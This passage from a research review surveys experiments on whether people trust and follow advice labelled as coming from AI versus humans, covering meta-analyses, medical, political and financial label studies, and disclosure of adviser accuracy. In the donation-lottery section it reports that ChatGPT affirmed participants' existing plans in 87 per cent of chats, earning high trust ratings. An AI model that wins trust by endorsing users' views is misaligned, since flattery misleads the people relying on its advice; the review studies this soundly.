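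*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of the paper, says, for example, that people are more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommends it, but rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it. The summary calls the decision-makers' preference for human advice strong but doesn't give its size. It also says bystanders view the two kinds of advice as equally valid, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference. The average difference can be near zero even if people prefer human advice in some studies and AI advice in others.

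People judging advice meant for someone else sometimes prefer human advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), they rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 measures. They thought the expert advice suited the person's situation better (by 0.39 standard deviations) and was less likely to mislead someone who knew little about finance (by 0.30). They rated advice from an online community no higher than the AI advice on trust or overall quality.

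### Two decades of experiments

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favorably to AI than to humans. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a very strong preference for humans (1.2 standard deviations) to a strong preference for AI (0.8).

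The preference for humans was largest in people's feelings (0.31), smaller in behavioral responses (0.22) and smallest in judgments of competence and performance (0.11). In studies from 2020 onwards, it had disappeared from the judgments but was still 0.19 for behavioral responses. This fits the pattern Jin and colleagues found. However, only 67 of the 440 effects came from what people actually did, and for those the average preference was 0.14, which could be due to chance.

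Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that the effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the evidence is weak when each feature of realism is taken separately. The preference for humans was 0.14 in studies of actual behavior and 0.23 in the others. It was 0.16 where participants' choices had real consequences for them and 0.22 where they didn't. But it was slightly larger in field settings (0.25) than elsewhere (0.21). All three differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

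Preferring a human is a mistake only if the AI is at least as good, and well over half of the effects came with no information about how the two compared. Where the AI performed worse, people preferred the human by 0.53 standard deviations. Where the AI performed better, they preferred the human by 0.11 standard deviations, which is not clearly different from zero and is based on only 35 effects. People therefore seem to have taken performance into account, but not to have preferred the AI when it was better.

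These experiments appeared between 2002 and 2023, so few could have involved a chatbot like ChatGPT. Most participants read a description of an algorithm or some other AI system and then answered questions about it.

### A less competent author, equally good advice

In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) tested text from ChatGPT 3.5 in four studies with 3,308 Americans. In the first, 1,003 people each read one answer, written by either a human expert or ChatGPT, to a question about a problem such as global warming or fake news. The researchers told half of the participants which one had written it. None of these questions had a single right answer, so the studies couldn't measure how often the advice was wrong.

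Participants who didn't know the author rated ChatGPT and the expert about equally competent, at 5.35 and 5.32 out of 7. Those who knew rated ChatGPT 4.95 and the expert 5.47. But knowing the author made no meaningful difference to how people rated the text or how willing they were to share it. Böhm and colleagues ran equivalence tests, which ruled out all but a trivial effect.

The next two studies used ChatGPT's advice on personal goals, such as saving money or quitting smoking. Again, people who knew that an AI had written the advice rated the author as less competent, by 0.43 points in one study and 0.30 in the other, but they rated the text about the same. Participants also rated their intention to follow the advice, which is the closest of these ratings to reliance. Knowing that an AI wrote the advice had no significant effect on this intention, but the equivalence tests were inconclusive,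 so a small effect remains possible.

In the last study, 1,004 people read one piece of advice about fake news from ChatGPT and one from an expert, without knowing which was which. They rated ChatGPT's advice higher, at 5.42 against 5.01. They then chose whether an AI or a human expert should advise them on a different problem. Only 23 per cent of the people who never learned which advice was the AI's chose the AI. The share was 32 per cent among people whom the researchers told after the ratings, and higher still among those who had clearly preferred the AI's text.

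These results suggest one reason why bystanders and decision-makers differ. Bystanders can usually read the advice they are judging, while people choosing an adviser have to guess how good the advice will be and may have only a label to go on. If this is right, the preference for humans in decisions is partly a preference about whom to ask, and is weaker evidence of what people do once they have read an AI's answer.

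Ratings also depend on what the researcher asks people to rate. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people said they were averse to getting advice from an AI, but they rated ChatGPT's personal advice as better, more effective and more authentic than advice written by people. The advantage shrank when they knew that ChatGPT had written the advice.

### High ratings and unchanged donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and had them decide how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a chat. Of the 572 people in the study, about 420 made the decision and the rest served as human advisers.

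People who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 on average, while those who talked to a human adviser gave an average of 4.35. The difference is 0.92 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the ChatGPT group would give a higher rating than one from the human-adviser group about 74 per cent of the time. The ChatGPT group also found the advice more convincing. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

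Maier and colleagues also calculated that their results for the two kinds of adviser were about five times as likely if there was no difference as under the alternative they tested. For ChatGPT against no advice, the ratio was only 2.4, and the margin of error is wide enough that talking to ChatGPT could have lowered donations by as much as £10.

We can't tell from the donations whether people ignored ChatGPT's advice despite trusting it, because both kinds of adviser recommended nearly the same amount. The sums they named averaged £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for human advisers. Suppose that both groups had planned to give £28 on average, and that everyone whose adviser named a sum gave that amount. ChatGPT named a sum in 64 per cent of chats and human advisers did in 33 per cent, so the average donations would have been about £34 and £31. An experiment of this size can't reliably detect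 a £3 gap, so it could have found no difference in donations even if everyone had followed the advice.

A better measure would be the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their original plan toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. Maier and colleagues could have calculated it for the 142 chats in which the adviser named a sum. It can't be calculated when the adviser suggests what the person already planned to give, because the gap is then zero.

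ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. People tended to give higher trust ratings to advisers they saw as agreeing with them. An adviser can therefore get a high rating by endorsing a person's plan, and the person would make the same decision whether or not they relied on the endorsement.

ChatGPT might have provided a better test if it had recommended larger donations. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it adapted to the person it was advising and suggested sums close to what other participants suggested.

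### Why the results don't line up

The studies used very different human advisers. In the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues combined, people preferred human experts to AI by 0.27 standard deviations but showed no preference between AI and non-experts. Böhm and colleagues compared ChatGPT with an expert. In the study by Maier and colleagues, the human advisers were other participants, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for ChatGPT. Many people would rate ChatGPT above a stranger who writes a few lines about malaria but below a doctor.

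Another difference is how much people had seen of the adviser. Participants who read one short text had little besides the label from which to judge its author's competence. Those who had a live chat could judge whether the adviser had answered their questions, given facts and explained its suggestion. Labels seem to have mattered less in the chats. Only 64 per cent of those advised by a person believed they were talking to one, but ChatGPT's advantage in trust remained when Maier and colleagues looked only at that 64 per cent.

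The decisions also differed in whether money was at stake. People who choose a human expert in a survey don't have to pay for the advice or follow it, and people who say they intend to save more money don't have to save any. The lottery involved real money, though each person had only a chance of winning it. Outside the laboratory, an expert may charge a fee or have no appointments for weeks, so people who would choose the expert in a survey may ask a chatbot instead.

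In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-option questions that had right answers, mostly about physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions in live chats before answering again. The researchers controlled how often the language model was wrong by telling it which answer to argue for. In their fourth experiment, the advisers had argued for the right answer on either all or half of the earlier questions. On the last question, participants took the language model's side 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers, who were other participants.

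When people discussed questions with right answers with a language model or a fellow participant, the kind of adviser affected their choices. Trusting an adviser is a good reason to change your answer to a physics problem, but in the lottery a person could believe everything ChatGPT said about mosquito nets and still want to keep the money. This difference may not fully explain the results, because Jones and colleagues' advisers argued for an assigned answer, while ChatGPT mostly went along with what people had already planned. None of these experiments varied one of these features while keeping the others the same.

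The word "trust" can refer to people's behavior or to their ratings, so a headline that people trust AI more than humans could mean either. Jones and colleagues describe their 83 and 65 per cent as how much participants "trusted" the advisers, although the figures measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers call such behavior "demonstrated trust" and call ratings "perceived trust".

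### Do people who trust an adviser more follow it more?

Two groups can differ in both trust and reliance even if the most trusting individuals are not the ones who rely most. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments on older forms of automation and found that the correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low. They also found that as a system became more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as use. A designer who measured only trust would therefore overestimate the change in behavior.

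The donation study offers a little evidence about language models. The correlation between how trustworthy people found their adviser and how much they said the advice had changed their mind was 0.42 for human advisers and 0.17 for ChatGPT. Differences in trust would then account for about 18 per cent of the variation with human advisers and 3 per cent with ChatGPT. The gap may be chance, since it is one of 45 that Maier and colleagues compared. People also gave both answers after deciding, and a report of having changed one's mind is itself a rating rather than a measure of what someone did.

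In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with an AI, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice when all participants were analysed together. But the correlation was negative within each of the three groups for which the paper gives a figure (−0.35, −0.35 and −0.17, although the last could be chance). This can happen when groups differ in both trust and compliance. If one version of a system makes nearly everyone trusting and compliant, and another makes nearly everyone wary, combining the two groups produces a positive correlation, even if the more trusting people within each group follow the advice slightly less often.

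One participant's remark suggests how distrust could lead to more agreement: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If the AI is usually right, people who check its answers will often agree with it. They then follow the advice because of the evidence, and their low trust rating doesn't reflect that.

Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied more on AI than on human experts, even though they said they trusted the experts more. In interviews and think-aloud sessions, they criticized AI for invented facts, shallow reasoning and poor mathematics. The paper attributes their reliance on AI to social barriers that make it harder to approach an expert than a chatbot. Böhm and colleagues removed any such barrier by letting people choose an expert with a click, which may be why so many chose one.

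The timing and wording of the question matter too. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that a general tendency to trust doesn't predict reliance on AI. The paper describes a more specific test, in which people rate their trust in the AI after each problem and researchers check whether they change their answer when it disagrees with them on the next one. Because the rating comes before the choice, people can't adjust it to fit that choice.

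### What a rating leaves out

Experiments that change only the label can show that people treat the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. This matters because a low opinion of AI may stop people from asking it at all. But a score on a seven-point scale has no correct value. When people rate an AI author's competence at 4.95 and a human expert's at 5.47, the AI's rating might be too low, the expert's might be too high, or both might be reasonable guesses about authors of that kind. An average rating also can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR, which depend on people's choices.

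Researchers could make the trust question easier to check by asking people how many of an adviser's next 100 answers they expect to be right. If people say 60 and the adviser gets 85 right, they undertrust it. Some of them may still follow nearly all of its advice because they expect to get only 40 right on their own.

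## What happens when people are told that the advice comes from an AI

Telling people that advice or text came from an AI, known as source disclosure, matters more when they don't already know it. People who open ChatGPT know that a program will answer them, but they may not know that a language model drafted a reply from their clinic or a paragraph that a friend forwarded.

### What a change of label can show

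Researchers isolate the effect of a label by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated source. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes such a design for financial advice. Some participants see each piece of advice with its true source (an AI, an expert or an online community), some see no source, and some see a false one.

Other experiments hide the source and compare an AI's text with a person's. They show which text people prefer, but not how people would react to learning who wrote it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, participants didn't know that their adviser was an AI.

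The comparison group matters too. If people rate advice lower under an AI's name than under a doctor's, the AI's name may lower the rating or the doctor's may raise it, and researchers need a group that sees no label to tell which. Even that group isn't neutral, because readers guess who wrote the advice. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked people who had read an unlabeled message who they thought had written it. Of those people, 39 per cent said a human, 31 per cent said an AI, and the rest were unsure.

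### Medical answers with and without a name

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues hid whether the medical answers came from doctors or an AI. They took 150 patients' questions, with doctors' replies, from the telemedicine site HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56 per cent as high in accuracy and 44 per cent as low.

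In one experiment, 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and did no better than guessing. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source:

| Answers from | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

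People rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors', and the differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust AI answers too much.

Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may not have been very bad. Four physicians marked each answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and an answer with one "accurate" and three "maybe accurate" marks went into the low group. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, rated the AI's answers about as accurate, strong and complete as the doctors'. Three of the original four, who knew which answers came from the AI, rated its answers lower on all three measures. Knowing the source may have led the first panel to judge some answers too harshly, but the panels were small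 and made up of different people, so something else may explain the gap.

The doctors' replies were also not a very demanding standard. Hedrih (2025) notes in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that doctors tend to answer on such forums voluntarily and may aim to be useful rather than thorough.

These results are compatible with the lower ratings that Reis and colleagues found under an AI label, because Shekar and colleagues varied the text and hid the source. Their participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers 0.41 standard deviations more than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones 0.19 more. If naming the sources lowered trust in the AI's answers relative to the doctors' by 0.28 standard deviations, as in the first experiment by Reis and colleagues, people would still trust the accurate AI answers slightly more than the doctors' but the inaccurate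 ones slightly less. They would then be less ready to accept AI answers, but no better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

Shekar and colleagues also tested labels. They told each of 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI, regardless of who had written them. The labels made little difference overall, but people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they were told a doctor had written them, with no such effect for the low-accuracy answers. If that pattern is real, naming the AI reduces trust in its good answers and leaves trust in its bad ones unchanged, which is the opposite of what a warning label should do. But only about 33 people saw each label, too few to detect an effect of the size that Reis and colleagues found, so the labels may also have affected trust in the low-accuracy answers.

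#### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* tested labels on a much larger group. In July 2025 the researchers showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which someone asked for health advice. They told some that the adviser was a licensed nurse, some that it was an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and some that it was ChatGPT. These are the average ratings, with the first two rows covering questions about eggs and cholesterol and about chest pain:

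| | Nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should take the advice (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the adviser (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The AI label affected ratings of the adviser more than judgments about whether to follow the advice. The nurse's advantage over the AI was nearly 0.6 standard deviations for the adviser's competence. It was roughly 0.3 for the credibility of the advice and 0.2 for whether the patient should follow it, estimated from how widely answers varied in a third scenario, about freezing one's eggs. Böhm and colleagues likewise found that people rated ChatGPT as less competent but did not rate its advice lower.

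Describing the AI as a medical specialist didn't make people discount its advice less. The discount was also about the same whether the advice fitted common expectations or was accurate but went against them. People who were skeptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the "AI nurse" as more competent, so telling patients that advice comes from an AI may reassure some of those least inclined to listen to a clinician.

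Everyone in this study had noticed the label, because the researchers dropped anyone who couldn't say who had given the advice. Patients who skim a message may miss its label, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

Research outside medicine also shows that people can favor a language model's advice but discount text that is labeled as an AI's. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes one in which people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. In another, people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert.

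### Marking the AI down or the human up

Unlike any of the medical label experiments, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) included an unlabeled group in an experiment where people judged fallacious arguments. Compared with no label, naming a human author raised trust by 0.86 points, while naming an AI changed it by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Crediting a human with AI help raised trust by 0.56 points. The gap in trust between the human and AI labels therefore came almost entirely from extra trust in the human, which was misplaced because the arguments were bad.

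*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* found a similar result. People rated the AI's advice 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. Changing the label on the expert's own advice made comparatively little difference.

An AI label can still lower ratings when readers would otherwise assume that a trusted person or institution wrote the text. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real health messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had written them. People who saw a label saying that an AI had generated or edited the messages rated them 0.16 points less credible, out of 7, than people who saw no mention of AI.

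Labeling the messages "generated by AI" lowered their ratings by about a fifth of a standard deviation, though they still scored about 6 out of 7. When Long and colleagues said nothing about AI, participants didn't suspect it, so the label probably removed the credit that readers give to the agency's staff. Changing the label to "edited by AI" didn't reduce the loss. Denying that AI was involved had no clear advantage over not mentioning it.

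### Telling people early or late

Long and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn about the AI only after reading the messages. One group read all four messages without a label. The researchers then told them that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI to make such messages and had decided not to disclose it. This group rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower on the seven-point scale than people who had seen the label from the start.

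People who received the late notice learned both that the agency had used AI and that it had hidden this. They may object to the concealment much more than to the AI. An agency that volunteered the information a week later might lose less trust, but Long and colleagues didn't test this.

People who saw the label from the start also learned slightly less. Long and colleagues say they retained 17 per cent less information, but that figure is the fall in the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants got about 79 per cent of the questions right on average. From that level, a 17 per cent fall in the odds means getting about 76 per cent right, or roughly a quarter of a question fewer out of eight.

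The only behavior the study measured was whether people clicked a link for more information. The label made no detectable difference, but clicks were so rare that the study could have missed a halving or doubling of the odds of clicking.

This trade-off between early and late disclosure applies to organizations that send out AI-written advice under their own name. Someone who asks a chatbot directly knows from the start that the advice comes from an AI.

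### Experiments in which the label changed little

Ratings fell in most of the experiments above, but researchers who measured how far people moved towards the advice have found smaller effects or none. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 Berkeley students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects. They stated how likely they thought each option was, saw advice from a GPT-3.5 model, and could then revise their probabilities. Zhang told some students that the adviser was an "AI chatbot" and others that it was an "expert." All of them learned the right answer after each question and could win prizes for accuracy.

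Zhang adapted the weight of advice to probabilities, measuring how far students moved from their first confidence in the recommended answer towards certainty. He predicted that they would give more weight to advice labelled as coming from a chatbot than from an expert, but the label made no significant difference. Among students who saw an answer without a justification, calling the adviser an expert changed the weight by −0.03, with an uncertainty range from −0.14 to 0.09. The average weight was 0.37, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. "Expert" was also vague, and students may not have pictured anyone much better than a chatbot.

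On average, the students gave the advice too little weight. A weight of 0.61 would have earned the best score. They gave the advice similar weight under both labels, which suggests that distrust of AI had little to do with the shortfall. When students thought the adviser had less than a 10 per cent chance of being right, it was right 42 per cent of the time. They also expected too much of the chatbot in elementary mathematics and too little in ten other subjects.

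Using the advice unevenly hurt the students' accuracy more than using too little of it. Zhang scored the answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The students scored 0.673. If they had given every piece of advice their own average weight, and adjusted the other options in proportion, they would have scored 0.588. Raising that weight to 0.61 would have lowered the score only slightly more, to 0.556. Most of the difference arose because students ignored some advice completely and followed other advice too confidently, which labeling the source does not correct.

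#### Political messages

Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all the messages, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author. They all stated their support for the policy before and after reading the message.

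The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. They moved people 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that could be due to chance. The uncertainty range runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so at worst the AI label reduced the messages' effect by about 30 per cent. There was almost no difference between the AI label and no label.

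Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Leaving out people who doubted their label widened the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.82 points, which was close to statistical significance. But this removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

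The label may have had less effect because it called the source an "expert AI model", which endorses the AI as well as identifying it. The messages were also factual and logical, and Gallegos and colleagues think an AI label may weaken such messages less than it would weaken personal stories. The study can show that the label made little difference, but not whether people were too easily persuaded, because there is no correct amount for someone's opinion about student athletes to change.

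Disclosing who wrote a text can also make readers more careful, whether the author is a human or an AI. Joy Buchanan and William Hickman asked people to rate the accuracy of statements written by ChatGPT and by humans. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people trust humans more than Chat GPT?*, participants who had to guess the author trusted statements more when they believed a human had written them. Participants who were told the author were equally skeptical of human and AI statements, and they paid for fact-checking more often.

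### When people follow advice more because it comes from an AI

In some experiments people rely more on advice when they think it comes from an AI. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave online workers identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Under both labels, the advice was the average of about 50 people's answers, which the researchers sometimes shifted. It was right between 73 and 81 per cent of the time, and the researchers told all the workers that the adviser was 80 per cent accurate.

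When workers had to date paintings, recognize American cities or guess people's incomes from census data, they changed their answers more often if told the advice came from an AI than if told it came from a person. When they had to spot sarcasm, they changed their answers more often if told it came from a person. This matched their expectations, since between 62 and 67 per cent thought an AI would do better than the average person on the first three tasks, while 80 per cent thought a person would do better at spotting sarcasm.

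The label affected whether people used the advice at all. Those who did use it changed their answers by about the same amount under either label. The label may therefore affect only whether people consider the advice, which would help explain why it can matter a great deal to some people and not at all to others in the same experiment.

The workers were comparing an AI with ordinary people, not with a nurse or a policy expert. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) compared an AI with both kinds of human adviser. Students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then saw an estimate from GPT-4, from other participants or from experts in linguistics. They gave more weight to GPT-4 and to the experts than to other participants, but whether GPT-4 or the experts got more weight differed between two rounds of the experiment. The label may not be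 the only reason for these differences, because each source gave its own estimates and GPT-4's were better than the other participants'.

*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) studied how people used advice in a game where their choices affected their own payment and that of others. It reports that merely knowing the advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. As a result, they and others in the game often did worse.

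This is the strongest evidence that telling people advice comes from an AI can cause overreliance. It is sensible to follow a better adviser against one's own judgment, but these participants also had information that contradicted the advice. The researchers designed the game to be independent of any subject, though, so participants couldn't check the advice against professional knowledge, as a doctor or lawyer could. They also describe their work as a study of AI recommender systems, which may affect people differently from a chatbot that argues for its advice.

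### Telling people how accurate the adviser is

People told only that their adviser is an AI have to judge for themselves how good it is, but researchers can also tell them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed which contestant was honest, saw an AI's guess, and could switch to it. They all knew that the adviser was an AI, but only some knew how often it was right.

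The guesses came from GPT-4, which was right on 56 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. By choosing which transcripts to use, the researchers created three advisers of different quality:

| The AI's accuracy | Result when people didn't know it | Result when people knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worse than their own first guesses | About as good as their first guesses |
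| 40% | Slightly worse, possibly by chance | No better than their first guesses |
| 60% | Better than their first guesses | Better, with similar reliance on the AI |

Once people knew how accurate the advisers were, they relied less on the two weaker ones but no less on the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues' explanation is that participants had assumed the AI would be fairly good at spotting lies, so the accuracy figure was news to them only when the AI was worse than they had expected.

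Within each row of the table, the comparison between the two groups is fair because both saw the same transcripts and the same guesses. The rows are not directly comparable with each other, because each adviser came with its own five transcripts and some sets were harder than others.

Telling people how accurate an adviser is can therefore correct their reliance in a way that telling them it is an AI can't, because an AI adviser might be right 20 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. But an overall figure doesn't show which answers are wrong. With the worst adviser, people who knew its accuracy only got back to the level of their own guesses.

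The source of advice still matters to people when they are told how accurate it is. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the AI and the human adviser were both 80 per cent accurate, but participants preferred whichever one they expected to be better at the task. They may have doubted the figure, or assumed that it didn't apply equally to every question.

It is also unclear which accuracy figure to give for a chatbot. The game-show adviser did one job, but a chatbot answers questions on many subjects and is much more accurate on some than on others. Zhang's students misjudged the chatbot in 11 of the 25 subjects, and a single figure for all 25 would have left many of those mistakes uncorrected. Separate figures for each subject would help more if people read them.

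### Which comparisons go with which result

Arranged by what the researchers compared the AI with, the results look less contradictory:

| AI label compared with | What researchers measured | Effect of the AI label | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor or nurse | Ratings of medical advice | Lower | Reis and colleagues; *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* |
| No label, on a health agency's messages | Ratings of credibility | Slightly lower | Long and colleagues |
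| No label, author unclear | Trust ratings; change in policy views | No clear change | *Label Over Logic?*; Gallegos and colleagues |
| An unnamed "expert" | Weight of advice; change in policy views | No clear change | Zhang; Gallegos and colleagues |
| Ordinary people | Changed answers | Higher or lower, depending on the task | Vodrahalli and colleagues |

Klingbeil and colleagues belong with the studies in which the label increased reliance, and they also measured choices.

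The effect of an AI label seems to depend most on which human adviser the AI is compared with. Zehnle and colleagues also found that people preferred human experts to AI but had no such preference for non-experts. The effect also depends on what people would have assumed about the source without a label, which is probably why the AI label lowered the credibility of messages from the CDC but not trust in anonymous arguments.

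It is harder to say how much the discount depends on the outcome measure. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from ratings, while studies that recorded changed answers or choices found no clear effect, a mixed one or an increase. But the experiments with doctors and nurses as the human advisers all used ratings, and those that measured behavior mostly used weaker human advisers. Patients might well act differently on the same advice if they thought a doctor had given it. The closest test so far is the platform link that Reis and colleagues offered, where the label made no detectable difference.

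## Which tasks lead people to follow or discount the advice

People might discount an AI's advice on some kinds of question and accept it too readily on others. A researcher studying medical letters and one studying logic puzzles could then reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues made the broadest attempt to sort tasks this way in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They propose that people prefer an AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment; otherwise, they prefer the human.

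MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer an AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist painted a picture. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films because they want someone to consider their particular case, even though AI does about as well as people or better at both. According to the article, Lu attributes this to people liking to see themselves as unique and thinking of AI as working by rote.

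### Evidence from 93 kinds of decision

Qin and colleagues tested the idea on 442 effects from 163 studies, which had 82,078 participants and covered 93 decision contexts, such as cancer diagnosis. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalization was needed, and the researchers used these ratings to sort the studies into four groups.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives these averages, in standard deviations, with eight outliers removed. A positive number means that people preferred the AI. The results of four out of five new studies of the same kind should fall within the range in the last column.

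| How coders saw the task | Effects | Average preference for AI | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 106 | +0.27 | −0.14 to +0.67 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI not more capable, personal treatment needed | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to +0.15 |
| AI not more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to +0.17 |

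The averages fit the framework, but three of the four ranges include zero. If results follow a bell curve, about one in five new studies in the first group would find that people preferred the human, and a similar share in each of the last two groups would find that they preferred the AI. The type of task therefore gives only a rough idea of what a particular experiment will find.

The second row matters most for the framework because, under the simpler rule that people prefer whichever adviser they think is better, they would prefer AI there. It also has the least data, with 27 effects from 14 samples. Its range widened to between −0.88 and +0.15 when the researchers instead split high and low ratings at the median.

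How emotional a task was did not substitute for how personal it was. Where coders thought AI was capable, people had no clear preference, whether the context was emotional or not.

Coders rated the tasks, and they may have seen them differently from the participants. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see screening job applications as impersonal while the applicants see it as very personal. A single rating can't capture both views.

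The studies are also old. The latest articles listed in the supplement date from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Many of the studies are about service robots, self-driving cars or hiring software. Participants could rarely describe their own situation to the system and get a reply about it, as people can with a chatbot.

#### From preferences to errors

Preferring a human isn't an error if the human is better at the task. For example, MIT Sloan lists running an experiment with human participants among the tasks people would rather leave to a person, and AI had not yet been shown to do this competently.

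The framework is about how capable people think an AI is, so people should rely on it too much or too little when that belief is wrong. Two experiments on impersonal, factual questions fit this. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, people answering questions about film details relied too much on a model that was nearly always wrong. In Zhang's, students underrated a chatbot in ten subjects and gave its advice too little weight overall. The errors went in opposite directions even though the kind of task was much the same.

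### One task with several advisers

The framework would predict a preference for AI in spotting machine-written text, because the task is impersonal and people may expect one program to recognize another's writing. Fu and Hanaki gave Japanese students 30 news articles. People wrote ten of them, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote another ten, and the other ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued.

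The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. Fu and Hanaki scored accuracy as 100 minus the average error in percentage points. A student who always answered 50% would have scored about 60.

| Adviser | Sessions | Accuracy of the advice | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 2023–24 | 72.1 | 0.59 |
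| Other students | 2023–24 | 71.9 | 0.33 |
| Students from the earlier sessions | 2025 | 71.6 | 0.32 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 69.2 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 2025 | 72.2 | 0.51 |

In the first sessions, students' estimates scored about 71 before they saw any advice, so they were about as accurate as either adviser, ChatGPT or a fellow student. As a rough standard, people should give an equally accurate adviser a weight of 0.5. By that standard, students relied slightly too much on ChatGPT and far too little on one another, although the task was the same.

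In 2025, students gave the linguists' advice more weight than ChatGPT's, although the linguists' estimates were slightly less accurate. Fu and Hanaki warn against comparing the two closely, because they hadn't paid the linguists for accuracy. ChatGPT's advice also got less weight than before. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to detect machine-written text had changed, but the share of students who expected ChatGPT to outperform humans was not detectably different from before.

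### Difficulty and self-doubt

Fu and Hanaki expected students to rely more on advice for the mixed articles, where they had to estimate a proportion instead of recognizing a single author. But the weight students gave to advice was about the same for all three kinds of article.

The mixed articles may not have been harder, so this doesn't rule out an effect of difficulty. In the analysis that covers the 2025 sessions, students' first estimates were 3 or 4 points less accurate on articles written entirely by humans or entirely by machines than on mixed ones. A cautious guess near 50 has only a small error when the true figure is also somewhere in the middle.

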